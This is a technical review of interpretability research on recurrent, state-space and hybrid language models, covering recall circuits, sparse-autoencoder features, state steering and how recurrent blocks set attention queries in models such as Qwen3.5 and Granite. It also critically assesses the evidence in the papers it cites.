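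Three months later, a second group, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), reported a similar shift in a smaller model. *Towards Universality* compares Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, which has the same vocabulary and training data. It studies *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". They found that Mamba's induction circuit is similar in structure to a transformer's, except that Mamba often writes a token's information into the state at the next position. They call this the *Off-by-One motif* and trace it to the convolution. Since the shift appears in two models and two tasks, an analyst should check the next position before concluding that a layer ignores a token.

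Wang and colleagues also compared features extracted from the models with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sparse sums of learned directions. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens.

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of another Pythia trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
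| Features from a second autoencoder on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average correlation only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did. Matching features tended to lie at the same relative depth in both models. The strongest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, suffix or punctuation mark, which two models with the same vocabulary would be expected to share. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Correlated activity doesn't show that the two models compute a feature in the same way.

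### How small models learn associative recall

*Associative recall*, the key-value task that Parnichkun and colleagues also used, lets researchers control what a model has to remember, unlike the ordinary text used to train the models above. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3, the value paired with C. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) uses a variant with several questions per text.

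In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025, revised January 2026), Arora, Rathi and colleagues used the version with one question to find out how different architectures solve the task. They trained two-layer models on texts with 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. They compared attention, Mamba and DeltaNet with Based, which combines a short-convolution layer with a linear-attention layer, and with H3, Hyena and BaseConv, which are built around convolutions or older state-space layers.

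Their test replaces the relevant key with a wrong one, which makes the question unanswerable, then restores the correct activation at a single position between the two layers. If restoring the *value's* position recovers the answer, the first layer must have copied the key there, which is the first step of induction. If restoring the *final* position recovers it, the first layer retrieved the answer by itself, which the researchers call *direct retrieval*. If only restoring the *key's* position works, the second layer does all the retrieval.

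The table shows the probability of the correct answer, in percent, for models with 256-number token vectors.

| Model | Intact | Wrong key | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
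| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based use induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena retrieve the answer in the first layer. This difference would not be visible from accuracy alone. Results from one-layer models confirm the difference. Attention fails the task with one layer, but a one-layer Mamba reached 96.3% accuracy, higher than the two-layer version's 91.3%.

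Mamba still has to associate each key with its value inside that layer. Arora and colleagues found that it fails completely without its short convolution, or with a window of one token, and succeeds once the window covers two. They then restored activations just after the convolution and found that, in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, the first layer's convolution had moved the key's information to the next key. In "A 2 C 3", both A and 2 reach the position of C, where the recurrence can store them together. This resembles the one-position shift in the pretrained models, because here too the value enters the state one token late.

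The convolution forms the association and the recurrence then retrieves it. The researchers count this two-step process as induction, though whether to call it induction or direct retrieval is mostly a matter of definition. The position where the association forms may depend on the window size. A two-token window at C can't reach back to A, so models with that window probably form the association at the value instead.

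In ordinary language, related words are often not adjacent. Arora and colleagues therefore designed *Associative Treecall*, in which a model reads text generated from a random grammar and must identify which word governs another. The distance between the two words varies, so a fixed shift can't always connect them. Mamba matched or outperformed every other architecture on this task. Without its convolution, it still reached 93.4% accuracy, using two-layer induction much as attention does. So although Mamba depends on the convolution in the simpler task, its recurrence can learn to connect related words without it.

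The models succeed on this task partly by memorisation, because the grammar makes some answers more likely than others. When the researchers tested word pairs left out of training, every architecture did much worse, and attention fell from 95.6% to 68.1%. They had also given all the models position embeddings by mistake, which generally lowers the recurrent models' scores. This mistake affects the comparison of mechanisms less than the ranking by accuracy, but neither shows how a large pretrained model recalls information.

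### Recurrent networks that learn linear attention

Training can also produce attention-like computation in networks whose equations contain no keys or queries. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, proved that linear recurrent layers with multiplicative gates can compute linear attention exactly. One way to see this is to write the state of linear attention entry by entry:

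sₐᵦ,ₜ = sₐᵦ,ₜ₋₁ + kₐ,ₜ vᵦ,ₜ, oᵦ,ₜ = Σₐ qₐ,ₜ sₐᵦ,ₜ

A gate before the recurrence can multiply each element of the key by each element of the value. A recurrence without decay adds up the products, a second gate multiplies the totals by the query, and a linear map sums the results. The state needs one entry for each pair of key and value elements, so keys and values of length 8 need 64 entries.

Zucchet and colleagues then examined trained networks and found that gradient descent had produced this construction. On simple in-context learning tasks, where a model must infer a rule from examples in its input, the networks had learned the same algorithm that attention-based models use. These tasks are much simpler than language modelling, so the result doesn't show what RWKV or Mamba contains. It does mean that an analyst can't always identify keys and queries from a layer's equations, since the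 network may spread them across its gates and linear maps.

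## Sparse features and steering

A network can spread one concept across many channels, so that no single channel reveals it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which *Towards Universality* used to compare Mamba with Pythia, look for directions that combine channels. From an activation vector x, an SAE computes feature strengths z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec z + c

The columns of W_dec are the directions, or *features*, and each entry of z is the strength of one feature on the current token. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping most of z at zero. An L1 penalty encourages this by adding a term proportional to the sum of the strengths to the training loss. TopK instead keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The *expansion factor* is the number of features divided by the length of x, which is usually well above one.

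Training rewards only good reconstruction from few terms. Whether the model itself uses a feature is a separate question, which takes an intervention to answer. In a recurrent model, researchers have applied the method in three places:

| Place | Input | What the network must reproduce | A feature is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Token vector | The same vector | A direction in the residual stream |
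| Layer map (*transcoder*) | Vector entering a block | The block's output | A direction to detect and a direction to write |
| State | State matrix | The same matrix | A matrix |

### Comparing residual-stream features in Mamba and Pythia

The same kind of SAE works on the residual streams of Mamba and a transformer. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. They counted a feature as firing on a token if its activation was above zero. For each pair of Mamba and Pythia features, they computed the Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires), and they kept the best Pythia match for each Mamba feature.

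Nagaraj and colleagues found that 12,285 of 12,288 Mamba features (99.98%) had a best-match score above 0.35. They call these features aligned and conclude that the two architectures learn nearly the same concepts. But the highest score was only 0.41, at which two features that fire equally often share 58% of their firings. They also chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the scores, so the 99.98% mostly reflects how tightly the scores cluster.

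Whether such scores are high depends on how often the features fire. Two unrelated features that each fire on 1% of tokens would score about 0.005, far below 0.35. But a Mamba feature that fires on 40% of tokens scores 0.40 against any Pythia feature that fires on every token, whatever the two represent. Counting any strength above zero as firing makes such dense features more likely. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no chance baseline and suggest sampling random pairs to get one.

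The dictionaries also differ in size. The Mamba SAE has an expansion factor of 16 and 12,288 features, while the ready-made Pythia SAE has a factor of 64 and 32,768 features. A larger dictionary can raise the scores by offering more candidates for each best match. It can also lower them by splitting a broad concept into several narrow features. Repeating the matching with a random 12,288 of the Pythia features would measure the effect of extra candidates, but removing the effect of splitting would require training both dictionaries at the same size.

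This difference matters most for the paper's claim about the few features that match poorly. One Mamba feature fires on slashes in web addresses, on the hyphen in "K-12" and on capitals inside a Spanish title. Its closest Pythia match fires only on line breaks after the time "5:00" in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited state forces unrelated formatting into one feature, but a dictionary with fewer features could have the same effect. They argue that the mixture is too orderly to be explained that way, but they concede that this argument is only qualitative, and a single pair of features isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

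They also found Mamba features that fire on the "External links" heading near the end of an article, and propose that these features reset the state. The SAE reads the residual stream, so it can't show whether the state resets. Recording the layer's decay at those headings would test the idea directly.

The earlier comparison in *Towards Universality* is stronger evidence that the two architectures share features, because it included a second Pythia trained from a different random start as a baseline.

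### A transcoder for the whole Mamba block

A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its features describe a computation and not only a representation. In transformers, researchers usually train one on the feed-forward network. Mamba has no such network, so *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, a blog post without an accompanying paper, trains a transcoder on the entire Mamba block.

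The drawback of this choice is that the transcoder receives only the current token's vector, while the block's output also depends on its state. In the first layer, two texts that end in the same word give the transcoder the same input even though the block's outputs can differ, so at best it can learn the average output for that word. The post acknowledges that the features can't separate the current token's contribution from that of earlier tokens and calls this a minor issue in practice, but it gives no reconstruction error.

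The post uses the frozen mixing matrix to follow information between tokens. The contribution of channel h at token s to a later feature is the product of the channel's token-to-token weight, its input at s, and the feature's sensitivity to that channel. The convolution and gate are represented only by the ratio of each activation after the step to its value before. The author calls this a "brute approximation". It misses the copying between neighbouring tokens that complicated the knockout experiments, and the ratio becomes unstable when the earlier activation is near zero. The whole-block matrix of Zimerman and colleagues would handle the convolution and gate exactly for a given text.

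The example circuit comes from a four-layer Mamba trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. After "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited". After "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", it predicts "hungry", and one feature in the second layer becomes strongly active. Artificially activating that feature makes "hungry" the top prediction after "I'm so" alone, and turns stories that begin "Once upon a time" towards food and cooking. The post traces the feature mainly to one first-layer channel that carries information from the word "eat".

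The interventions support the claim that the feature promotes words about food, but they don't test the path from "eat", which was inferred from the approximate attribution. An experiment could test that path by removing the word's contribution to the one channel and checking whether the feature weakens.

### Why a state matrix needs a different decoder

An ordinary SAE can take a state matrix as input if the matrix is first flattened into a vector. For a head with 128-dimensional keys and values, each feature is then a vector of 16,384 numbers. Reshaped into a matrix, a feature can have any rank up to 128, whereas the layer's writes to the state always have rank 1.

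For example, suppose a flat SAE learns the 2 × 2 identity matrix as a feature. A query of (1, 0) reads (1, 0) from it, and a query of (0, 1) reads (0, 1). A single write kvᵀ can't do this, because every query reads a multiple of the same value v from it. The identity feature must combine at least two writes, so it can't stand in for a single write.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), a single-author preprint, therefore restricts every feature to the form κνᵀ, where κ takes the place of a key and ν the place of a value, so each feature needs 128 + 128 = 256 numbers. The printed equations mix two orientations of the state matrix, so anyone reimplementing them should check which factor is multiplied by the query. With this restriction, reconstruction error was at most about 8% higher than a flat SAE's in layers 1 and 9 of the main test model, but 75% higher in layer 17.

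### Replacing one write

The main experiment uses the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B:

1. Run the model on 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens, record a head's state after every token, and subtract the average state.
2. Train 2,048 features to reconstruct these states, with at most 32 active at once.
3. At a given token, find the feature with the largest strength z.
4. Remove the layer's own write, βkvᵀ, from the state and add zκνᵀ in its place.
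5. Run the rest of the model and measure how far its next-token probabilities have moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed.

Young compares this with deleting the write and with inserting a random outer product at the same strength. The table gives median divergences for one head in each of three layers, over 4,851 tokens in total.

| Layer | Learned feature | Write deleted | Random write | Feature better than deletion |
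|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

Overall, replacing the write with the feature did better than deleting it at 92.4% of tokens, but deletion is a weak baseline. The median divergence was 63% lower than after deletion in layer 9, and less than 30% lower in the other two layers. In a separate analysis of layer 9, the replacement still changed the model's top prediction at about 40% of tokens, compared with 63–70% for deletion. The feature therefore recovers part of what the write contributed.

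The size of these effects is uncertain, though the order of the three conditions is better supported. Elsewhere in the preprint, Young gives median divergences of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual features, roughly a thousandth of the pooled figure for layer 9. Deleting every write matched to one large group of features raised the prediction loss by only 0.005 bits per token, which is hard to reconcile with a median divergence above 1 for a single deletion.

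The result also didn't require the special decoder. Young trained a flat SAE on the same states and kept only the strongest rank-1 part of its reconstruction at each token. Substituting this part beat deletion at 91.36% of tokens in layer 9, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. The matrix-shaped features had a clear advantage only on Mamba-2, with 82.9% compared with 76.3% in a first test.

Results on other models varied widely:

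| Model | Recurrent layer | Tokens tested | Feature better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gated DeltaNet | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | Mamba-2 | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated DeltaNet | 600 | 48% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | DeltaNet | 395 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | RWKV-7 | 6,591 | 45.3% |

Three of the five models were at or below chance. Young's discussion nevertheless states that features beat deletion in RWKV-7, which the 45.3% contradicts.

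The features probably failed on DeltaNet because Young trains them on states, which accumulate many writes, but tests them as substitutes for single writes. In a model with decay, recent writes make up much of the state, so features trained on states are partly suited to replacing writes. This DeltaNet has no decay, and a single direction built up over the whole text accounts for 98% of its state's variance. Its best features pointed almost exactly along the layer's writes, with a median cosine of 0.997, but still failed as replacements. The same explanation only partly fits Qwen3.5-4B, which does have decay. Its SAE reconstructed the states with a smaller error than the 0.8B model's, so poor reconstruction can't explain the failure there either. Training on the writes themselves would be a natural next step.

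Young attributes the differences between models to the rank of their writes, and treats Mamba-2 and gated linear attention as writing diagonal updates. But both layers write an outer product, as DeltaNet does. The layers differ in their transitions, so the comparison doesn't isolate write rank.

Labels for individual features need caution too. On the main head, only 316 of the 2,048 features were ever active on held-out text. Young describes one as responding to delimiters next to list numerals and another as responding to pieces of newly introduced names. But when he retrained the SAE from different random starts, fewer than 1% of the features reappeared. The states evidently allow many different sparse descriptions, and these labels apply to only one of them.

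### Steering through the state

Because the recurrence is linear, Young can estimate what a small added write εκνᵀ will do to a later prediction. If later keys barely overlap κ, the write only decays, and the score of a candidate word changes by about

ε · G · (qᵀκ) · (uᵀW_oν)

Here G is the product of the decays since the write, q is the later query, W_o is the head's output map and u is the word's output vector. The printed formula leaves out W_o, although the steering experiments include it.

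Young reports that the formula explains 98% of the variation in measured score changes and has no fitted parameters. The appendix, however, describes fitting G by least squares with a separate value for each combination of prompt, feature and word, which makes a close fit easy to get. On 2,000 new writes, the formula predicted the direction of the effect reasonably well (the sign was right 84.6% of the time) but its size poorly (predicted and measured sizes had a correlation of 0.16).

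To steer the model, Young chose the value direction that should favour a target word and wrote it at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the layer's own writes. Target words that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations of 20 tokens, compared with a third without steering. The stated design had 30 prompts, five positions and eight target words in four groups, which implies that these 300 trials covered only two words. Words in the other three groups, which started much lower in the ranking, never appeared at any steering strength. The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2.

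Another test changed style instead of a single word. In Qwen3.5-4B, Young amplified features that are most active at sentence boundaries. At ten times their usual strength, line breaks fell from 16.8 to 13.4 per 400 tokens, while random features at the same strength raised them to 19.0. At five times their usual strength, the sentence-boundary features reduced line breaks further, to 11.2. A similar attempt with features for proper nouns, in a different layer, had no effect.

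Paulo and colleagues added vectors to the states of Mamba and RWKV-5 in 2024, although Young believes their own later work was the first to steer a model through a recurrent layer's memory.

### Amplifying a supposed bottleneck

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, aim to improve a model's general performance, not to push it towards a word or behaviour. They look for a place where Mamba squeezes information through too few directions, and then multiply the activations there by a constant. For Mamba-130M, the procedure has four steps:

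1. **Choose a layer.** Stochastic parameter decomposition splits the model's weights into components and estimates how much each contributes. The entropy of these contributions peaks at layer 20 of 24.
2. **Choose activations.** Of the layer's 768 activation dimensions, which the paper calls subspaces, 668 vary strongly across texts. The researchers call these "delta-sensitive", after the step size Δ that controls Mamba's updates.
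3. **Test each one.** Setting a dimension to zero lowers next-token accuracy by more than 2% for 435 of them and changes it by less than 2% in either direction for another 155.
4. **Amplify.** The first group is multiplied by 5 and the second by 2, factors that a search on general text had selected.

The method changes 590 of 768 dimensions, or 77% of the layer, which is a lot for a narrow bottleneck.

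The headline result of *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* is an average improvement of 8.27%. The conference abstract gives this figure for five models and six benchmarks, but the full paper gives it for seven models. Slides by Sunku Mohan and colleagues describe it as a gain in next-token prediction accuracy. None of these sources specifies whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points.

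The other numbers don't resolve this. For Mamba alone, the paper reports an average gain of 23.32% and a largest gain of 17.5%, on the instruction-following test IFEval. An average can't exceed the largest value, so either the two figures use different scales or one is wrong. Elsewhere the paper uses "pp" for percentage points, which suggests that a plain percentage is relative, but its notation is too inconsistent to be sure.

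Their own control experiments raise a larger problem:

| Change to Mamba-130M | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove layer 20's activations | 63.5 | 77.0 |
| Remove layer 20's delta-sensitive dimensions | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| Amplify them by 5, on the tuning text | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Amplify them, on IFEval | 72.5 | 72.5 |

Removing layer 20 raised accuracy by 13.5 points, while removing any of the four neighbouring layers lowered it. If layer 20 carried essential information through a narrow channel, removing it should have lowered accuracy too. Sunku Mohan and colleagues reply that the layer is fragile and concentrates too much on a few directions, so both removal and amplification can help. This explanation is hard to test because it fits opposite results. It also fits poorly with step 3, where removing most of the same dimensions one at a time lowered accuracy.

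The last row contradicts the reported 17.5% gain on IFEval. The choice of dimensions did matter in that experiment, since amplifying random ones gave 67.0% and amplifying all of them equally gave 61.5%. But amplifying the chosen dimensions only avoided the damage that the other choices caused.

The entropy criterion is ambiguous as well. By the paper's definition, high entropy means contributions are spread across many components, which is the opposite of a bottleneck. The slides state that low entropy marks a bottleneck, yet layer 20 has the highest entropy and effective rank in the model. The peak may still reflect something real, because the researchers find a similar layer 83–90% of the way through five sizes of Mamba, though this consistent location doesn't establish what the layer does.

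Some of the benchmark scores are also hard to interpret. Three sizes of unmodified Mamba all scored 100% on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, after the researchers cut its texts to 256 tokens.

The results show at most that rescaling one late layer helps on these versions of the tests. As further support, the researchers trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which averaged 81.7% on RULER, up from 72.6% for the original. The redesign adds three parallel recurrences with different decay rates, sparse attention, extra gates and several other changes. The researchers didn't test these separately, so the added attention or the slower decay could explain the improvement without any bottleneck at layer 20.

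## What recurrent layers contribute in hybrid models

Experiments show that the recurrent layers in hybrid models help determine what the softmax-attention layers look up. Earlier studies had attributed nearly all retrieval from the text to the attention layers.

### Evidence that attention does the retrieving

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes retrieval as a two-step process. A *gather head* collects the content of a short segment, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, at the segment's last token. An *aggregate head* in a later layer then selects the relevant summary and copies it to the position where the model answers. Both transformers and attention-free models develop these heads, but the heads in attention-free models concentrate their weights less sharply, and these models need more aggregate heads for the same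 task.

In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention, disabling nine attention heads at the final token reduced accuracy on MMLU from 64.3% to 34.9%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in which the model must give the letter of the right answer, and guessing scores 25%. On tasks that depend mainly on stored knowledge, accuracy stayed at 70%. The recurrent layers were intact but couldn't make up for the disabled heads.

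In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) disabled every attention head while the model generated its answer. Jamba and two sizes of RecurrentGemma all dropped to 0% accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a text of up to 4,096 tokens. Repeating the text and the question, which can help attention-free models, didn't restore any retrieval. Jamba still found nearly every fact with five of the 32 heads in each attention layer active.

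The threshold is uncertain because one passage of the paper puts Jamba's collapse at six heads per layer and another at four. The paper also reports that the 15% version keeps 84% of Jamba's MMLU performance but loses only six points, and these figures are inconsistent. Six points would be 16% of the original score only if that score were 37.5, but it must have been higher, because removing all attention lowered it by about 42 points.

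In a third study, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much removing each one hurt performance on a key-value lookup task. They kept the top heads, replaced the rest with recurrent heads, and trained the resulting model to imitate the original. The new model reached 49% of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tasks when it kept no attention heads and 95% when it kept ten.

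The researchers removed each head in turn from the version with 20 attention heads. Lookup accuracy fell below 70% when they removed any one of 11 attention heads, but only five of the 492 recurrent heads had the same effect. The comparison favours attention because the researchers had chosen those 20 heads for their importance to the same task. Removing heads one at a time can also miss a function that several recurrent heads share.

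Shrinking this model's recurrent state from 64 dimensions to eight, while keeping the same 20 attention heads, lowered lookup accuracy from 99.3% to 90.0%. With four dimensions, accuracy fell to 72.6%. The recurrent heads therefore still affect retrieval, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the two functions. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) reports that state size doesn't explain every failure in attention-free models either.

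Michalak and Abreu's experiment disabled attention, so it can't establish their conclusion that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. A softmax layer computes its query from the residual stream, which includes the outputs of the recurrent layers below it. Disabling attention stops the lookup regardless of which layers prepared the query. To find out what the recurrent layers do, researchers have to change those layers and leave attention running. For example, removing the low-rank recurrent heads of Qwen3-Next while keeping all its attention layers halved its score at finding hidden facts.

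### Removing and transplanting recurrent blocks

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) intervened on the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5 and the Mamba-2 layers of Granite 4.0. Each prompt lists eight key-value pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asks for the value of one key. It ends with the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the next token should be the value. They wrote 100 prompts in this format, 100 that use a bulleted list, and 100 that state the value before the key.

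They first cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each of its 32 layers in turn and read predictions from the layers that remained. Retrieval accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19, a softmax layer, which raised it 67% of the way from chance to the full model's accuracy. They call such a layer a *reader*. Knowledge of facts improved gradually with depth.

Qwen3.5-9B has three recurrent layers before each softmax layer, and the researchers treat each group of three as a block. They tested every block in two ways:

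- **Removal** sets the output of the block's recurrent layers to zero at every token and leaves the feed-forward networks in place. It tests whether the model needs the block.
- **Transplantation** uses two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. The researchers record the block's output at the last token of one prompt and insert it at the last token of the other. If the model then answers the first prompt's question, the block's output is enough to determine what the model retrieves.

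Two blocks stood out in the first format:

| Block in Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Reader's attention to the correct entry after removal | Answers redirected by transplantation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.83 | |
| Encode (layers 0–2) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Address (layers 16–18) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Transplanting the output of any block except Address changed no answers. Transplanting the Address output also redirected answers in the other two formats, 97% in one and 98% in the other.

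### Why removal missed the Address block

Removing the Address block has little effect on accuracy, even though the reader almost stops attending to the correct entry. Accuracy holds up because two later softmax layers, 23 and 27, attend to that entry instead. Recurrent blocks after Address carry a weaker signal about which key is in the question, and this is enough for layers 23 and 27 to locate the entry when the stronger signal from Address is missing.

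Accuracy also doesn't show the partial loss from removing Address, because it measures only whether the correct value ranks first. Removal cut that value's lead over an alternative from 23.8 to 11.6 points in the model's raw scores, but the lead stayed positive. In the value-first format, removal lowered accuracy to 0.76, so the later layers don't always compensate fully.

When later layers can compensate for a removed component, unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the component has no causal role. Here, measuring the reader's attention revealed the effect, as did transplantation, which gives the later layers a strong but misleading signal instead of no signal. But transplantation alone would have missed Encode, because replacing that block's output at the last token doesn't change how the model represents the dictionary. An analyst therefore needs both removal and transplantation, because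 they test different things.

The effect also depends on how many layers are transplanted together. In both Qwen models tested this way, transplanting any single layer of the Address block redirected no answers, while transplanting the whole block redirected 99%. In the smallest Granite model, transplanting one layer redirected 93%. Testing only single layers would therefore have missed the mechanism in Qwen.

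A frozen attention map of the reader would also leave out the Address block's contribution, because the block acts mainly by changing the attention weights.

### How the Address block sets the query

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the Address block controls the reader's query at the last token or its keys at the dictionary entries. They ran the model with and without the block, then combined the query from one run with the keys from the other. The correct entry received the most attention in every prompt when only the keys came from the run without the block, but in only about half the prompts when only the query did. The block therefore works mainly through the query.

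The recurrent state of the Address block holds the name of the key to retrieve, and the last token's read from that state supplies it to the softmax layer. To show this, the researchers ran two prompts up to the token before the last, copied the recurrent states of all three Address layers from one to the other, and let the second prompt process its own final token. This redirected 99% of answers. Copying the states of the Encode block or of the block just before Address redirected none, and neither did replacing the input to Address at the final token while keeping its original state.

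This doesn't demonstrate long-term memory, because the prompt repeats the key just before the answer and the recurrent state has to carry it over only a few tokens. The dictionary entry may be much further back, but the softmax layer reads it from its cache. Placing the only mention of the queried key far from the answer would test whether the recurrent state can preserve that key over a long text.

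The information also reaches the Address block by several routes. Leaving out any one of the three preceding recurrent blocks when computing the Address block's output did not stop that output from redirecting answers, but leaving out all three did.

*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a hybrid can solve a recall task by splitting the computation between its layers in a similar way. A Mamba layer accumulates the bits of the input into a vector, and an attention layer then uses this vector as its query. The experiments on Qwen and Granite show that trained models do something similar.

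### What the Encode block does

Removing the Encode block destroys retrieval, but the block seems to do something much simpler than Address. Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a linear map that processes each token separately, with no memory of earlier ones. Retrieval accuracy stayed at 1.00, while perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. Retrieval in this task therefore needs the block to transform each token's vector into a form later layers can use, but doesn't need its recurrence.

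Another test changed "apple=red" to "apple=yellow" and replaced the Encode output at "yellow" with the one recorded for "red". The model answered "red" in 98% of cases. Replacing the input embedding, the token's vector before the first layer, produced "red" in every case. The embedding already contains the token's identity, so the block passes it on and doesn't have to compute it.

Removing this block damages more than retrieval. Setting its recurrent outputs to zero raised perplexity to 1,059, so the model could barely predict text. A drop in retrieval accuracy after removing an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer has a special role in retrieval.

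### Exchanging blocks between Qwen and Granite

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether an Address block from one model family works in the other. The models represent tokens differently, so the researchers fitted linear maps between the two models' vectors, without changing either model's weights. They then replaced the receiving model's Address block with the donor's, which processed the receiver's text itself.

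The table gives retrieval accuracy for this replacement and for three controls: removing the block, replacing it with a linear map applied to each token separately, and inserting the donor's block with its recurrent outputs set to zero.

| Donor and receiver | Block removed | Linear map only | Donor without recurrence | Complete donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B to Granite 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
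| Granite 1B to Qwen 0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 9B to Granite 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 7B to Qwen 9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The controls show that the fitted maps aren't sufficient alone and that the donor's recurrence is necessary. But they don't show that the donor block has to be an Address block. The key appears shortly before the answer, so many recurrent blocks might be able to carry it forward. Inserting a different block from the donor would test this.

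The last row is a harder case. Granite 7B uses two Address blocks with a softmax layer between them, and the researchers ran the blocks in sequence without that layer. They also cut Qwen 9B off after layer 19 so that later readers couldn't compensate, which lowered its accuracy to 0.75 even with its own block. Under these conditions, the replacement recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost by removing the block.

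### Larger models use more Address blocks

The researchers repeated the removal and transplantation tests on six sizes of Qwen3.5. The largest, 35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. For models with several Address blocks, the table gives the result of removing or transplanting all of them together.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected |
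|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The 0.92 for the 9B model matches the average of its results on the three prompt formats.

In models with up to 9B parameters, a single Address block guides three readers because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, each Address block guides only some of the readers after it, and no single block can redirect the answer.

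Among the first five models, removal does less damage in larger ones, with a small exception between 4B and 9B. The 35B-A3B model is the largest, yet it depends heavily on its Address blocks. It also differs from the others in design, and one such model isn't enough to separate the effect of design from that of size. Total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a hybrid can compensate for a missing block.

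### Evidence from other hybrids

No independent group has repeated the Address-block experiments, but Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found a similar division of labour with a different task in *The Key Handoff*. Their prompts require two lookups. For example, one fact in the prompt is that Alice owns a ball, and another is her location. To answer where the ball is, the model must first find the name Alice and then use it to find her location.

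In one experiment, the residual-stream vector at the last token was moved from one story to another at each layer. Alice is in the office in the first story and in the garden in the second. The second story also puts Bob in the kitchen, on the same line that gave Alice's location in the first. The model should answer "garden" if the vector carries Alice's name, "office" if it already carries the first story's answer, and "kitchen" if it carries a position in the list.

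In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, the evidence for "garden" grew up to the input of the last attention layer, then fell sharply across that layer as "office" replaced it. Only four of the model's 28 token-mixing layers use attention, but they accounted for 95% of the change from name to answer. Eight heads in the last attention layer reproduced almost the whole effect.

Kale and colleagues tested what the recurrent layers carry by exchanging the layers' outputs between two stories that differed only in the name, Alice or Bob. In all four hybrids tested, exchanging the outputs of the most important layers moved part of the lookup from Alice to Bob. In Nemotron-H, however, exchanging the outputs of layers that had seemed unimportant strengthened Bob's lookup almost as much. Only exchanging the important layers' outputs also weakened Alice's lookup, so the evidence is clearer that these layers are necessary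 than that they alone carry the name.

In Nano, another hybrid, two attention layers use the name. The first uses up most of the name's effect, and a recurrent layer between them restores it. With the earlier sources of the name removed, replacing that recurrent layer's output eliminated 64% of the remaining effect, while the same change to a nearby comparison layer eliminated none of it.

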